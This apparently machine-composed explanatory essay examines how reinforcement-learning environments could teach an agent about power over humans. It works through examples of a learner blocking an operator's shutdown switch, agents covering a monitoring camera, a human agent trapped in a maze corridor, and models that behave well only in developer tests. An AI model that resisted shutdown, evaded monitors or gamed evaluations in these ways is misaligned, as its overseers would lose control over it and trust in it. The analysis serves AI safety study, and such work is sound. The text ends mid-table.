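# What a training environment must contain for an agent to learn about power over humans

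## What it means to learn about power over humans

A training environment is the setting in which an AI system acts and receives feedback while its developers are still shaping its behaviour. It may be a board game, a simulated office, a computer with files and a web browser, or a conversation with a person. The environment limits what the system can learn by acting. A system that only plays chess, for example, can learn a lot about chess but nothing about rent, because rent is not part of the game.

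That limit bears on a well-known argument about advanced AI. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) sets out the worry that very capable systems with faulty objectives might try to gain power over people, or to keep it when people want it back, because power helps with almost any objective. The systems in this argument understand what power would bring them, and they must learn this from text that people have written, from experience in training, or from both.

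### Learning by reward

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, using a number as feedback. The standard textbook account is *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto. It describes a learner, which the chapter calls the agent, and an environment, which is everything outside the learner. At each step the learner observes the state of the environment and chooses an action. The environment responds with a new state and a number, the reward. The learner's policy gives the probability of choosing each available action in each state. Training changes the policy so that the learner collects more reward over time.

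In chess, the natural reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw or any position before the end. Sutton and Barto advise against rewarding captures, since a program might then find ways to capture pieces while losing games.

The environment includes everything the learner cannot change at will, even a robot's own motors and the calculation of its reward. If the designers include a person who grades the learner's work or holds its off switch, that person is part of the environment too.

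Many tasks come in episodes. An episode is one run from start to finish, such as a game of chess or a trip through a maze, after which the environment resets and the next run begins regardless of how the last one ended. Within an episode, designers often discount later rewards. The quantity that the learner then maximises is

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and γ a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward fifty steps away counts for about half a percent of its face value. At γ = 0.99 it counts for about 61 percent. Episode length and discounting together set the horizon, meaning how far ahead consequences still count in training.

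The label "episode" can mislead. Carlsmith points out in a later report, *Scheming AIs* (2023), that a developer may call one chess game or one chat an episode because it looks like a natural unit, even though the training method pushes the learner to care about a longer period. The relevant period is the one over which training penalises the learner for ignoring consequences. A training run that lasts from January to July, for example, cannot penalise it for ignoring consequences more than six months away.

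Reward is only part of how developers make today's language models. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes the usual process in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of data, much of it text that people wrote. It takes no actions, and its predictions don't affect the passages that follow. Developers then train the model by reward. In the method the paper discusses, people compare or rate the model's outputs, a second system learns to predict those judgments, and its predictions serve as the reward. The model has an environment in the sense above only in this second stage, after it has already read a great deal about bosses, bribes and elections.

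Ngo and colleagues assume for simplicity that training stops before the public uses the model. *Scheming AIs* mostly assumes instead that developers keep sampling conversations with users and training on them. On that assumption, the environment includes real customers, who have money and opinions of the product.

### Power and strategic awareness

Carlsmith uses "power" loosely, for the type of thing that helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective in a given environment. Examples include money, computing capacity, energy, skilled labour, social influence and remaining switched on. What counts as power depends on the environment. Controlling the centre squares, for instance, helps with many plans in chess but has no use outside the game. Alexander Turner and colleagues have formalised a related idea in a measure called POWER.

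Carlsmith's term for understanding power is strategic awareness. He applies it to systems that make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, based on models of the world. Such a system is strategically aware if the models it plans with give a fairly accurate picture of what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people or the world around them. Carlsmith offers two test questions: what would happen if the system had access to more computing power, and what would happen if it tried to stop humans from turning it off. A strategically aware system could use the models it plans with to answer these about as well as people can. Carlsmith allows that strategic awareness comes in degrees.

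Game-playing programs can plan well without learning about power over humans. Carlsmith counts DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo as a planner, along with its successors AlphaZero and MuZero, because each uses a model of the game to choose moves that lead towards a win. These programs can also learn rich concepts. Ngo and colleagues cite research that found human chess concepts, such as "king safety", inside AlphaZero. AlphaGo still fails the test for strategic awareness because it models only the Go board. More computing power would probably help it win, but its model can't represent computing power or a person trying to unplug it.

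AlphaGo also has no tendency to protect itself from the person who can unplug it. None of its actions can affect the plug, so no training game could have rewarded it for protecting itself.

A related term, situational awareness, covers what a system can work out about itself and its circumstances. Ngo and colleagues include knowing that it is a machine-learning system running on hardware, which interface it acts through, and which behaviour its supervisors are looking for. The two kinds of awareness overlap, but a chatbot could correctly identify its maker and its supervisors' preferences and still have a poor model of what would happen if it controlled a bank account.

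### Five lessons about people

Carlsmith's test questions mention computing power and shutdown, but answering them well requires knowing which people would object, which would notice, and which could be persuaded. To learn about power over humans, an agent would therefore have to learn to predict several things, and an environment could contain what it needs to learn some of them but not others.

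One thing an agent can learn is who its operators are, meaning the people with the authority to instruct, correct or stop it. A new waiter learns within a week that the head chef can send him home and a loud regular customer cannot. An AI system that handles email must likewise work out who has authority over it when it receives instructions from its developer, the customer who pays for it and a stranger who has written to the customer.

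Oversight is a separate matter, because the people who judge work are often not the people who give orders. A schoolchild notices that the teacher checks the answers but never reads the working. An AI system would do the equivalent by predicting which of its actions a reviewer will see, how long the review will take, and what changes after a bad verdict.

Learning about power over humans also includes learning about shutdown. A builder whose client cancels a job halfway is left with a half-fitted kitchen and no final payment. From a few such cases, he learns what he loses when a client cancels, what tends to lead to it, and whether the client might hire him again. An AI system would need to predict what it would lose by being switched off, what tends to lead to it, whether it might be switched back on, and whether anything it has started would continue without it.

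Learning how people are persuaded means learning that their decisions can change and what changes them, including good reasons as well as flattery and lies. For example, a teenager who wants to borrow the car on Saturday asks after the dishes are done, and asks the parent who said yes last time.

The last lesson is that control of resources brings influence over other people. In a dry summer, the farmer with the only deep well needs the water for her own crops, but it also gives her a say in what her neighbours plant. Her influence lasts as long as the well and the drought do.

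Most of the conduct that worries Carlsmith would draw on several of these lessons. His examples of power-seeking include a system making backup copies of itself and increasing people's reliance on it. A system has little reason to plan for a backup copy unless it can predict shutdown. To deliberately make people rely on it, it would need a fair idea of what they lack and how they come to trust a supplier.

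### Knowledge and disposition

An agent can be able to predict what power would lead to without having a trained tendency to act on that prediction. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) gives the example of money. He has no doubt that money would help him achieve many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

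Thorstad uses the case to distinguish two parts of a common claim about AI. Power and certain other things may raise the chances of success for agents with a wide range of goals. Whether a wide range of agents would pursue those things, and how far they would go, are separate questions. For example, most people want their monthly pay, but few commit robbery to get more, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world.

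Carlsmith describes an AI counterpart, a system that runs an electrical grid and, because its objective is flawed, sends power only to town A when its designers meant it to supply town B as well. If this system were strategically aware, it could in principle seize extra computers to improve its calculations, or block the engineers who come to correct it. Carlsmith grants that it might never consider such plans, perhaps because training had reinforced habits of thought that steer away from them. He doubts that developers could easily produce such a system, since it would have to keep passing over plans that would serve its objective and that, according to its own model of the world, it could carry out.

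*Scheming AIs* describes another possibility, in which a model can predict that its overseers will penalise a behaviour and alter its goals afterwards, but goes ahead anyway because it cares only about the current episode.

A textbook example is enough to illustrate the reverse case, a disposition with no knowledge behind it. Sutton and Barto describe an office robot that collects empty drink cans. Its state is only whether its battery is high or low. It can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when the battery is low it can also go back to its charger. Each can earns one point. If the battery runs flat, the robot loses three points and shuts down until someone rescues it.

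Suppose, for illustration, that searching brings in two cans per period on average and waiting brings in one. Searching has an even chance of leaving a high battery low and an even chance of draining a low battery completely, and γ is 0.9. With the best choices afterwards, the expected return from a low battery is about 12.4 points for recharging, 12.2 for waiting and 11.3 for searching. A well-trained robot therefore recharges when its battery is low, which reliably avoids shutdown. The person who would have carried it back appears in its environment only as a loss of three points.

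Researchers disagree about how closely knowing about power is linked to pursuing it in capable systems. Carlsmith expects knowledge of power to show up in behaviour by default, at least where a system plans towards objectives that power would serve. He compares this to people who would never devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company but would cross the street to collect a billion-dollar cheque. Thorstad thinks the leading arguments do not show that systems would pursue power on anything like the scale a catastrophe would require. Bostrom (2012) argued both that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, and that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will still pursue similar intermediate ones.

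In a later essay, Carlsmith describes more precisely what determines whether an agent acts on what it knows. He gives the example of an employee considering whether to hack her company's payment system. She puts her chance of success at about half, the gain at ten million dollars, and the downside at a life on the run. Whether she tries depends on how content she is with her job, how much she wants the money, how much she minds lying and stealing, and how much she fears getting caught, so two employees could make the same predictions and choose differently. Time also matters, since an AI system with ten minutes to finish a coding task may have no use for extra computers that would take an hour to break into. Carlsmith judges that existing AI agents already meet many of the planning and motivation conditions for power-seeking, but he is less certain about the balance of incentives.

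An environment can train knowledge and disposition separately. Suppose that an attendant sometimes unplugs the Go program's machine in the middle of a game, that this counts as a loss, and that a lamp the program can observe comes on shortly beforehand. If none of the program's actions affect the attendant, training can still teach it to lower its estimate of its chances when the lamp comes on. The program then has some crude knowledge about shutdown, but can do almost nothing with it except hurry. If the program can also lock the attendant out, training will favour doing so, even if the program has no model of the attendant as a person who makes decisions. So we should ask which features of an environment would teach a learner to predict what power over people brings, and which would train it to use that power.

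## What reward can and cannot teach

Training updates the policy using the actions the learner takes and the returns that follow, which limits what reward can teach the learner about other people.

### How reward changes behaviour

Developers who train language models by reward commonly use policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains that these methods suit language models because a model can write an enormous number of different responses. The policy is a neural network with weights θ. In each training cycle, the learner plays a batch of episodes, picking actions at random according to its current probabilities. The training program adds up the reward that came after each action and compares the total with what the learner normally gets from that state. It then changes the weights slightly to make actions that did better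 than usual more probable and those that did worse less probable.

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, list several formulas for the direction of this change. One of them is

g = E[ Σₜ A(sₜ, aₜ) · ∇θ log πθ(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Here πθ(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the learner takes action aₜ in state sₜ, and ∇θ log πθ(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction in which to move the weights to make that action more probable. Σ adds up the steps of an episode, and E averages over episodes. The program replaces θ with θ + ηg, where η is a small number that sets the size of the change. A is the action's advantage:

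A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s, and V(s) is the expected return from s given the learner's current action probabilities. Training reinforces an action in proportion to its advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), which is how far its expected return exceeds the average. If every action in a state leads to a return of 100, every advantage is zero and training changes nothing, even if 100 is a high return. If one action leads to 5 where the average is 3, its advantage is 2 and training makes it more probable.

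The program has to estimate advantages from samples. One method, PPO, trains a second network to predict V. Another, GRPO, has the model answer the same prompt several times, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. *ExTra* (2026) reports that answers with advantages near zero change the model little, and that the program sets advantages to zero when all the answers in a group earn the same reward.

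### When another agent matters to training

Now put an operator into the environment. Let o stand for what the operator does, such as stopping the episode or leaving it alone. The expected return from an action is then

Q(s, a) = Σₒ P(o | s, a) · R(s, a, o)

where P(o | s, a) is the probability that the operator does o after the learner takes action a, and R(s, a, o) is the expected return if that happens.

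If the operator cannot affect the return, R is the same for every o. The probabilities add up to one, so the operator drops out of the formula, and training puts no pressure on the agent to learn anything about the operator.

Suppose instead that the operator can affect the return, but no action of the learner changes what the operator does. Then P(o | s, a) is the same for every a, and no action can gain an advantage by changing the operator's behaviour, so training exerts no pressure to learn how to influence the operator. It may still exert pressure to predict the operator, as with the Go program whose lamp warned it that an attendant was about to unplug it. For example, say the learner can choose between steady work, which gives 1 point per step for 10 steps, and a project that gives nothing for 3 steps and then 2 points per step for 7. If an operator ends the episode after step 3 with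 probability p, steady work returns 10 − 7p on average and the project returns 14 − 14p. The project is better if p is below 4/7, so the learner gains from finding out how likely the operator is to stop it. If the operator instead took 3 points from the learner whatever it chose, the loss would cancel out of every advantage, and the learner would no longer have this reason to predict the operator.

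Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) prove a general version of this result in *Agent Incentives*. They draw a decision problem as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. In their sense, an agent has an incentive to influence a variable if its decision could affect its utility, the quantity it maximises, through that variable. They show that a diagram allows such an incentive if and only if a path of arrows runs from the decision, through the variable, to the utility. If the first half of the path is missing, the decision cannot affect the variable, and if the second half is missing, the variable cannot affect the utility.

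One example is a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. Posts change users' opinions and opinions change clicks, so the system can earn more reward by shifting opinions. The designers could instead reward it for the clicks that a separately trained model of the user's original preferences would predict. Changing the user's opinions would then no longer affect the reward.

Everitt and colleagues distinguish the incentive to respond to a variable from the incentive to control it. They note that an incentive to respond can be desirable, since a safe system should respond to its shutdown button.

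### Six conditions

Reward can teach a learner both to predict another agent and to influence it if the environment meets six conditions.

1. The other agent can affect the learner's return. Otherwise it drops out of Q.
2. The learner can affect the other agent. Otherwise reward can teach it at most to predict that agent and adapt.
3. The relation between them varies from one episode to the next. Otherwise the learner can memorise a fixed habit that earns as much as a prediction would.
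4. The consequences fall within the horizon. Otherwise they never enter the returns that training compares.
5. Exploration reaches the relevant actions. The formula for g averages over actions the learner takes, so an action it never takes adds nothing.
6. The learner can observe or infer what the other agent will do. Otherwise it cannot fit its behaviour to the case in front of it.

These conditions describe where reward exerts pressure, but a learner may not respond to that pressure if its network is too small or its training run too short.

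### A switch worth blocking

Suppose a learner gets 1 point for each step it works in a 10-step task. After step 3, an operator ends the episode with probability p. At step 1, the learner can either work or block the operator's switch. Blocking the switch forfeits that step's point but guarantees that the episode runs to the end. The learner works on every other step.

Blocking returns 9 points. Working returns 3 points for certain and 7 more with probability 1 − p, an average of 10 − 7p. At p = 0.5, that average is 6.5, so blocking is better by 2.5 points. The two are equal at p = 1/7, or about 14 percent.

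Suppose the learner currently blocks in a tenth of its episodes and p is 0.5. Its average return is 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 6.5 = 6.75, so blocking has an advantage of 2.25 and working has an advantage of −0.25. The signal is noisy because each episode of working returns either 10 or 3. Training makes working more probable after a 10 and less probable after a 3. The drops are slightly larger than the rises (3.75 against 3.25), so over many episodes the learner works less at step 1 and blocks more, until it blocks almost every time.

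The learner could acquire this behaviour without any concept of a person, like the Go program that locks its attendant out. The example also leaves out anything the operator might know about the task. The off-switch game, which models a learner unsure what its operator wants, includes that knowledge.

The diagrams of Everitt and colleagues would show a path from the learner's decision, through the switch, to its return at any p above zero. They would not show whether blocking the switch raises that return. At p = 0.1, the learner loses 0.7 points on average if it leaves the switch unblocked and a full point if it blocks it, so it earns more by working without blocking (9.3 points on average, against 9).

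### Taking the conditions away

When p is 0, the operator never uses the switch. Blocking still returns 9 and working returns 10, so training makes blocking less probable, but the learner never experiences being stopped. If someone later connects the switch to an operator who uses it, the learner will not have learned from reward that an episode can end early.

If p stays at 0.5 but blocking no longer prevents the operator from stopping the episode, blocking returns 5.5 and working returns 6.5. The operator still lowers the learner's return by 3.5 points per episode on average, but the learner can't prevent this, so reward teaches it to leave the switch alone.

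**Horizon.** A learner that counts only immediate reward compares 0 points for blocking with 1 for working, so it works, even though the operator stops half of its episodes. Discounting has a weaker effect of the same kind. Compared with working, blocking loses 1 point at step 1 and gains p points on average at each of steps 4 to 10. With discounting, the net gain at p = 0.5 is

−1 + 0.5 × (γ³ + γ⁴ + … + γ⁹)

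At γ = 0.9 this is about 0.9, so the agent still gains by blocking. It falls to about 0.01 at γ = 0.8 and about −0.5 at γ = 0.7. Schulman and colleagues' rule of thumb is that a discount drops effects more than roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps away. They use γ to reduce the noise in their estimates, in a problem where later reward matters as much as earlier reward. An engineer who lowers γ only to make training more stable could therefore also remove the lesson about the switch.

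A longer horizon makes blocking more attractive. If the block lasted into a second episode and training counted both returns, the break-even probability would fall to 1/14. This is one reason why worlds that do not reset matter.

In an experiment similar to the switch example, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, trained agents in a small grid world monitored by a camera. An agent is supposed to score with one block, but it can cover the camera and then score twice. The paper's method, also called MONA, updates each action on its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. Farquhar and colleagues prove that ordinary reinforcement learning gives an agent an incentive to control all later states and rewards in the episode, and that their method removes this incentive.

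*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final results of runs that the original researchers released. Agents under ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the camera 91.5 percent of the time and did the task as intended 7.7 percent of the time. With MONA the figures were 0.0 and 99.9 percent. The short horizon doesn't explain all of this difference, because the overseer's judgement also guided MONA agents towards the intended behaviour. In Heath's own short pilot runs, a trained model replaced the perfect overseer. The best of these agents never exploited the camera, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time, which Heath attributes to too little training.

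Farquhar and colleagues caution that MONA removes the incentive that reward creates, but a model could still exploit the camera for reasons it acquired elsewhere.

**Exploration.** Suppose now that the learner counts the whole episode but never tries blocking. If a single weight sets the probability q of blocking, through the usual S-shaped function that keeps it between 0 and 1, the average update to that weight is proportional to

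q(1 − q)(7p − 1)

At p = 0.5, this is 0.225 when q = 0.1, about 0.0025 when q = 0.001, and zero when q = 0. In a GRPO group, four episodes of plain work might return 10, 3, 3 and 10, with advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. All four updates apply to the same action at step 1, so they cancel, and the learner learns nothing about blocking even though it has often met the operator.

**Variation and observation.** When p is 0.5 in every episode, "always block" is the best policy and a prediction doesn't help the learner. Suppose instead that the operator is away in half of the episodes, so that p is 0 in those and 0.5 in the rest, and that a lamp is on only when the operator is present. On average, always blocking returns 9, always working returns 8.25, and blocking only when the lamp is on returns 9.5. The extra half point per episode rewards the learner for reading the lamp. Without the lamp or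 any other clue, "always block" is the best policy again.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that makes good decisions across a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate model of what causes what. The model only has to cover variables that affect the agent's utility, so it could leave out an operator who has no effect on that utility. The proof also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't change those variables, so it applies to forecasting what an operator will do but not to blocking the operator.

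Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, cover agents that do change their environment. They consider an agent that can pursue many different goals, each a sequence of up to n sub-goals, and whose chance of success is never more than a fraction δ below the best possible. By offering such an agent either-or goals and noting which one it goes for, an observer can work out the probabilities that govern its environment. For an event with probability P, the error is at most

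√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a probability of 0.5, with n = 51 and δ = 0.1, this comes to about 0.105. They also prove that an observer can learn nothing about these probabilities from an agent that is perfect at goals about only the next step. That fits the horizon condition, since such an agent needs no model of later consequences.

The theorem assumes that the agent observes everything and can reach any state from any other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that see only part of their environment. After a permanent shutdown, the agent cannot reach any other state, so the original theorem does not strictly cover the case that matters most for power. It also does not show that the agent uses its model for planning.

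Richens and colleagues suggest that simple goals in a world with a single agent could be enough to produce a wide range of human-like abilities, without a complex social life. This might be true of general abilities, but a world with one agent contains no operator, so a model of that world can't include how an operator behaves.

### Knowledge without reward

Many systems learn both from reward and from predicting their observations. Prediction does not depend on whether the other agent affects the return or whether the learner can affect the other agent.

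Suppose the learner has to predict, before step 4, whether the operator will end the episode, and training penalises it by −log₂ of the probability it gave to what happened. If p is 0.5 and the learner has no clue to the decision, its best prediction is one half for each outcome, and its penalty is 1 bit per episode. If a light shows the operator's decision in advance, a learner that reads the light perfectly has no penalty. Training therefore pushes it to read the light even if the episode gives no reward and the learner cannot act on what it sees.

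An agent can then plan with what it has learned by prediction. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that model-based agents have traditionally used models of how their surroundings change to predict the consequences of actions and plan ahead. Ngo and colleagues describe one such agent, PlaNet, which has separate models of how states follow one another and of reward. It simulates many sequences of actions, scores them with the reward model and refines its plan. If an agent like this had observed blocked switches, perhaps in recordings of another agent, it could work out that blocking returns 9 and working returns 6.5 without blocking a switch itself.

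Language models also start from prediction. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that later training draws out and refines one of them, the assistant. On this account, much of the model's knowledge comes from pretraining, and reward helps determine the assistant's dispositions.

What a model has read affects which behaviors it tries during training. A network with random weights might try to block a switch in one episode out of a million, so it would have about a 1 percent chance of trying even once in 10,000 episodes. If a model has read about jammed switches and tries blocking one in every thousand episodes, it is almost certain to try within 10,000, and reward will then reinforce what it tried.

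So the claim about the six conditions holds for reward but not for training as a whole. A model trained to predict can learn things about power that reward alone would never teach it, but only from data in which operators act and people or machines respond to them.

### Choosing between whole models

Developers also train several versions of a model and keep the ones that do best. This selection between whole models happens outside any episode, and it can favour behaviour that the reward inside the episode discourages.

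Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, used a small game to test whether learners trained only on immediate reward would give some up to get more later. Each learner plays against its own previous move, and cooperating loses half a point now but gains a full point on the next step. These learners should never have learned to cooperate, and almost none did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the lowest-scoring fifth with copies of the highest-scoring fifth. Large populations then often learned to cooperate, even though each learner's own updates still counted only immediate reward.

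Krueger and colleagues say the incentive to cooperate was always present but hidden from the learners until the copying revealed it. They could mostly hide it again by rotating learners through different copies of the game, so that one learner's sacrifice benefited another. This did not work in a simulated news service, where population-based training made recommendations more accurate but also changed users' interests faster and further.

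Copying could have the same effect on the switch example. Suppose 20 learners count only immediate reward, but through some quirk one of them always blocks. On any single episode at p = 0.5, a learner that works has an even chance of scoring 10 and beating the blocker's 9. Over 100 episodes, the workers average about 6.5, typically give or take 0.35, and the blocker averages 9. If developers keep the learners with the highest total score, they will keep the blocker and bring back a lesson that the short horizon had removed.

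Such choices can depend on more than scores. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* is about AI systems that might come to pursue whatever gets them selected. These "fitness-seekers" include reward-seekers, which pursue high reward in the current episode, and influence-seekers, which aim to keep influencing how the AI behaves, even when that means giving up reward.

Developers could distinguish reward-seekers from influence-seekers with honest tests, in which they genuinely offer an AI full control over its own training process inside a sealed container. A reward-seeker that believes the offer would set its reward to the maximum, while an influence-seeker would decline because it predicts that developers will remove a model that accepts. Redwood Research argues that developers who keep discarding the models they catch may end up with influence-seekers, or with reward-seekers that no longer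 believe the tests are honest.

In the switch example, suppose developers run a few test episodes and throw out any model that blocks. A model that never blocks passes, and so does one that blocks in ordinary episodes but not in tests. The second model gives up 2.5 points per test but is kept, and to behave this way it must predict what the developers will do after seeing the results. The developers act as the controlling agent, although no reward in any episode depends on them.

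The argument about influence-seekers rests on reasoning about selection, not on an experiment that produced one. Redwood Research says it is far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise. A follow-up essay, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that this way of predicting an AI's motives leaves out the AI's own reflection and the ideas that AI systems may pass to one another, and that reflection might be the dominant cause of those motives. It also says that very different motives can produce the same behaviour in training. In the switch example, a learner that blocks out of habit, one that blocks to earn more points and one that blocks to stay switched on all get a return of 9 and receive the same reinforcement. The difference would matter only in an episode where those motives called for different actions.

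Selecting between models also shapes them less precisely than reward does. Choosing one model out of 20 conveys at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, of information, whereas reward can adjust the weights after every batch of episodes. Developers who compare a handful of models are therefore unlikely to give a model a detailed understanding of the developers' procedures if it lacks one. But if one of the models already has that understanding, they could pick it without knowing why it did well.

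## Measuring power between agents in an environment

Whether blocking the switch benefited the learner depended on its particular reward. To find out whether an environment contains power relations at all, a developer needs a check that works across many rewards. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) provides a basis for one with POWER, a measure of how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many goals it might have.

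The researcher Edouard Harris explains the idea with the example of a person who expects to have a goal one day, doesn't yet know what it will be, and wants to be in a good position to achieve it whatever it is.

### Counting options

The formula is

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[ V*(s, γ) − R(s) ]

Here R is a reward function, which gives each state a reward, and V*(s, γ) is the highest discounted return that any policy can earn from state s under R. E is the average over random reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent did not choose its starting state. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the discounted sum into an average per step.

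Imagine a robot in a hallway with n rooms. It enters one of them on its next step and stays there for good. Each room pays a fixed reward per step, a random number between 0 and 1. The robot does best in the room with the highest reward, r, which brings it γr + γ²r + … = γr/(1 − γ). Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ leaves r, so the robot's POWER is the average of the highest of n random numbers. The chance that all n numbers fall below x is xⁿ, and the average is therefore

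1 − ∫₀¹ xⁿ dx = n/(n + 1)

This gives 0.5 for one room, 0.67 for two and 0.75 for three. A tenth room adds less than 0.01. A robot that is permanently switched off is in the same position as a robot with one room, so in this example a POWER of 0.5 means no control.

Counting rooms measures POWER correctly only if the robot can stay in each one. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that can stay in one state but must leave a second each time it visits. Its POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.59 at γ = 0.9, which is between the values for one room and two rooms.

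POWER also depends on which goals go into the average. If every goal rewarded only being switched off, the off state would have the highest POWER. To reach more general conclusions, Turner and colleagues consider what happens when the same rewards are assigned to the states in a different order. For example, a robot might end up in one of three rooms or be switched off. Four different rewards can be assigned to these four outcomes in 24 ways. Being off gets the highest reward in 6 of them, so the robot does better by staying on in the other 18. Turner and colleagues prove theorems that extend this reasoning to larger environments, and conclude that most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown when staying on leaves more options.

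### Closing a gate on someone

Suppose a person, H, stands in front of three rooms, and an AI agent, A, stands beside a gate. If the gate is open, H can reach all three rooms and has a POWER of 0.75. If A closes it, H can reach only one, and H's POWER falls to 0.5. If none of A's actions could change H's POWER, A would have no power over H in this sense. Likewise, if H holds a switch that would turn A off permanently, H can cut A's POWER from 0.75 to 0.5. In a small environment, a designer can calculate these numbers before training.

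Closing the gate does nothing for A if A's rewards depend only on where A is and H can't get in A's way. But suppose two of H's three rooms are beyond the gate, and these two are also A's only options. Each room holds one occupant, and H chooses first. With the gate open, H takes one of A's rooms two times in three, so A's POWER is 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 2/3, or about 0.56. With the gate closed, A can choose either room, and its POWER is 0.67. Closing the gate therefore gains A 0.11 and loses H 0.25, even though their goals are unrelated.

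Not all power is scarce in this way. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes friends ordering a pizza. They all like the same toppings, and they are so deferential that each would go along with any other's suggestion. Each friend could get any pizza, and no one's power reduces anyone else's. Tarsney expects power to become at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't give way. Similarly, if the simulated people in a training environment always gave way to the learner, the learner would have a great deal of influence over them and no reason to take away any of their options.

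### Two agents in a maze

Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, calculated POWER for two agents sharing a grid. Agent H stands for a human and agent A for a powerful AI. They gave H a random reward function and found its best policy while A moved at random. They then froze H's policy, gave A its own random reward function and found A's best policy against the frozen H. They repeated this for many pairs of reward functions and averaged each agent's return from each state over those pairs. H learns first because they assume a powerful AI would learn so much faster than people that human behavior would seem fixed to it.

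Harris had already studied how a longer planning horizon affects a single agent in a maze. At γ = 0.01, only the next step matters, so POWER is about equal at every junction. At a high γ, POWER concentrates in a few cells near the centre. Two junctions can offer the same four moves, even though one is at least ten steps from the far corner and the other is within seven steps of every cell. Harris took the concentration of POWER as a hint that far-sighted agents might compete, since they would value the same few places.

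The two-agent version used a maze with 31 open cells, giving 961 pairs of positions. H and A had unrelated rewards. Harris and Suo measured conflict by the correlation between H's POWER and A's POWER across these pairs. A correlation of −1 would mean that whatever improves one agent's position worsens the other's in proportion. For short-sighted agents (γ = 0.1), the correlation was −0.54. In one example, with H in the same cell, H's POWER was 0.680 when A stood in a corridor and 0.653 when A stood at a junction.

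A could not push or block H in this version. The conflict arises because each reward function assigns a value to a pair of positions, so H's rewards change whenever A moves. In a smaller example, H and A each choose one of two rooms, and H has a random reward for each of the four combinations. H learned while A moved at random, so it picks the room with the better average. If A can only be in one room, H gets 0.67 on average. If A chooses between two rooms to suit its own unrelated goal, H gets about 0.62. If A has the same rewards as H, it picks the better combination and H gets about 0.78. Giving A more freedom therefore hurts H when their goals are unrelated and helps H when they are the same. Harris and Suo likewise found that agents with unrelated goals tended to compete over valuable positions, and that agents with identical goals valued positions identically.

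How far this carries over depends on how much the other agent's location matters to each agent's goals. Two people looking for a quiet room in a library would notice each other far more than two people looking for different books.

Harris and Suo then barred the two agents from standing in the same cell. For far-sighted agents (γ = 0.99), the conflict grew, and the correlation moved from −0.32 to −0.45. A could now trap H in a dead-end corridor by standing at its entrance, and A's POWER was highest when H was inside and A was close enough to block the entrance. For short-sighted agents, the same rule reduced the conflict, from −0.54 to −0.45, because both agents had less POWER when they stood next to each other.

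A longer horizon therefore increased conflict only when the environment also gave A a way to obstruct H that would benefit A later. Blocking became valuable fairly abruptly as γ rose above about 0.9. To block H, A must give up a good position and stand at the corridor's mouth. A benefits from being able to trap H even if it never does. In reply to a reader, Harris noted that A's POWER was higher when it kept its own options than when it blocked H.

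The main weakness of these experiments is that the human agent, H, learns its policy before the trained A arrives and never changes it afterwards. A person who had been trapped in a corridor once would probably stay out of it. In several runs, A's own POWER barely depended on H's position, and Harris and Suo suspect this was because A could exploit H's fixed policy so efficiently. They also report that A's behaviour while H was learning affected the results fairly strongly, and they describe their findings as examples rather than a systematic study.

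The calculations find each agent's best policy directly, so A doesn't have to discover the trap by exploring. A learner trained by reward could never find the trap, even though its POWER would be just as high.

### Helping one person at another's expense

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, trained their agents in Disempower-Grid, a test suite of small grid worlds with a user, a bystander and an AI assistant. The grids in the experiments were five cells by five. The user and the bystander walk towards goals, and each goal reappears elsewhere once its owner reaches it. The assistant can move boxes that get in the way. Its reward depends only on the user.

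Yang and colleagues measure influence by how much information a person's next three actions carry about the state that follows, which they call effective empowerment. In the gate example, if H picks a room at random, H's choice carries log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, when the gate is open and 0 bits when it is closed. Turner and colleagues' POWER is based on the best possible play for each goal, whereas effective empowerment is based on what the person actually does. The assistant "disempowers" the bystander if the bystander's empowerment over the episode is lower than it would be with an assistant that acts at random.

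The researchers compared rewarding the assistant for raising the user's empowerment with rewarding it for working out the user's goal and helping the user reach it. They tested both rewards with four sets of abilities and 100 random layouts for each set. The table gives the share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

| What the assistant can do | Paid for the user's empowerment | Paid for serving the user's inferred goal |
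|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
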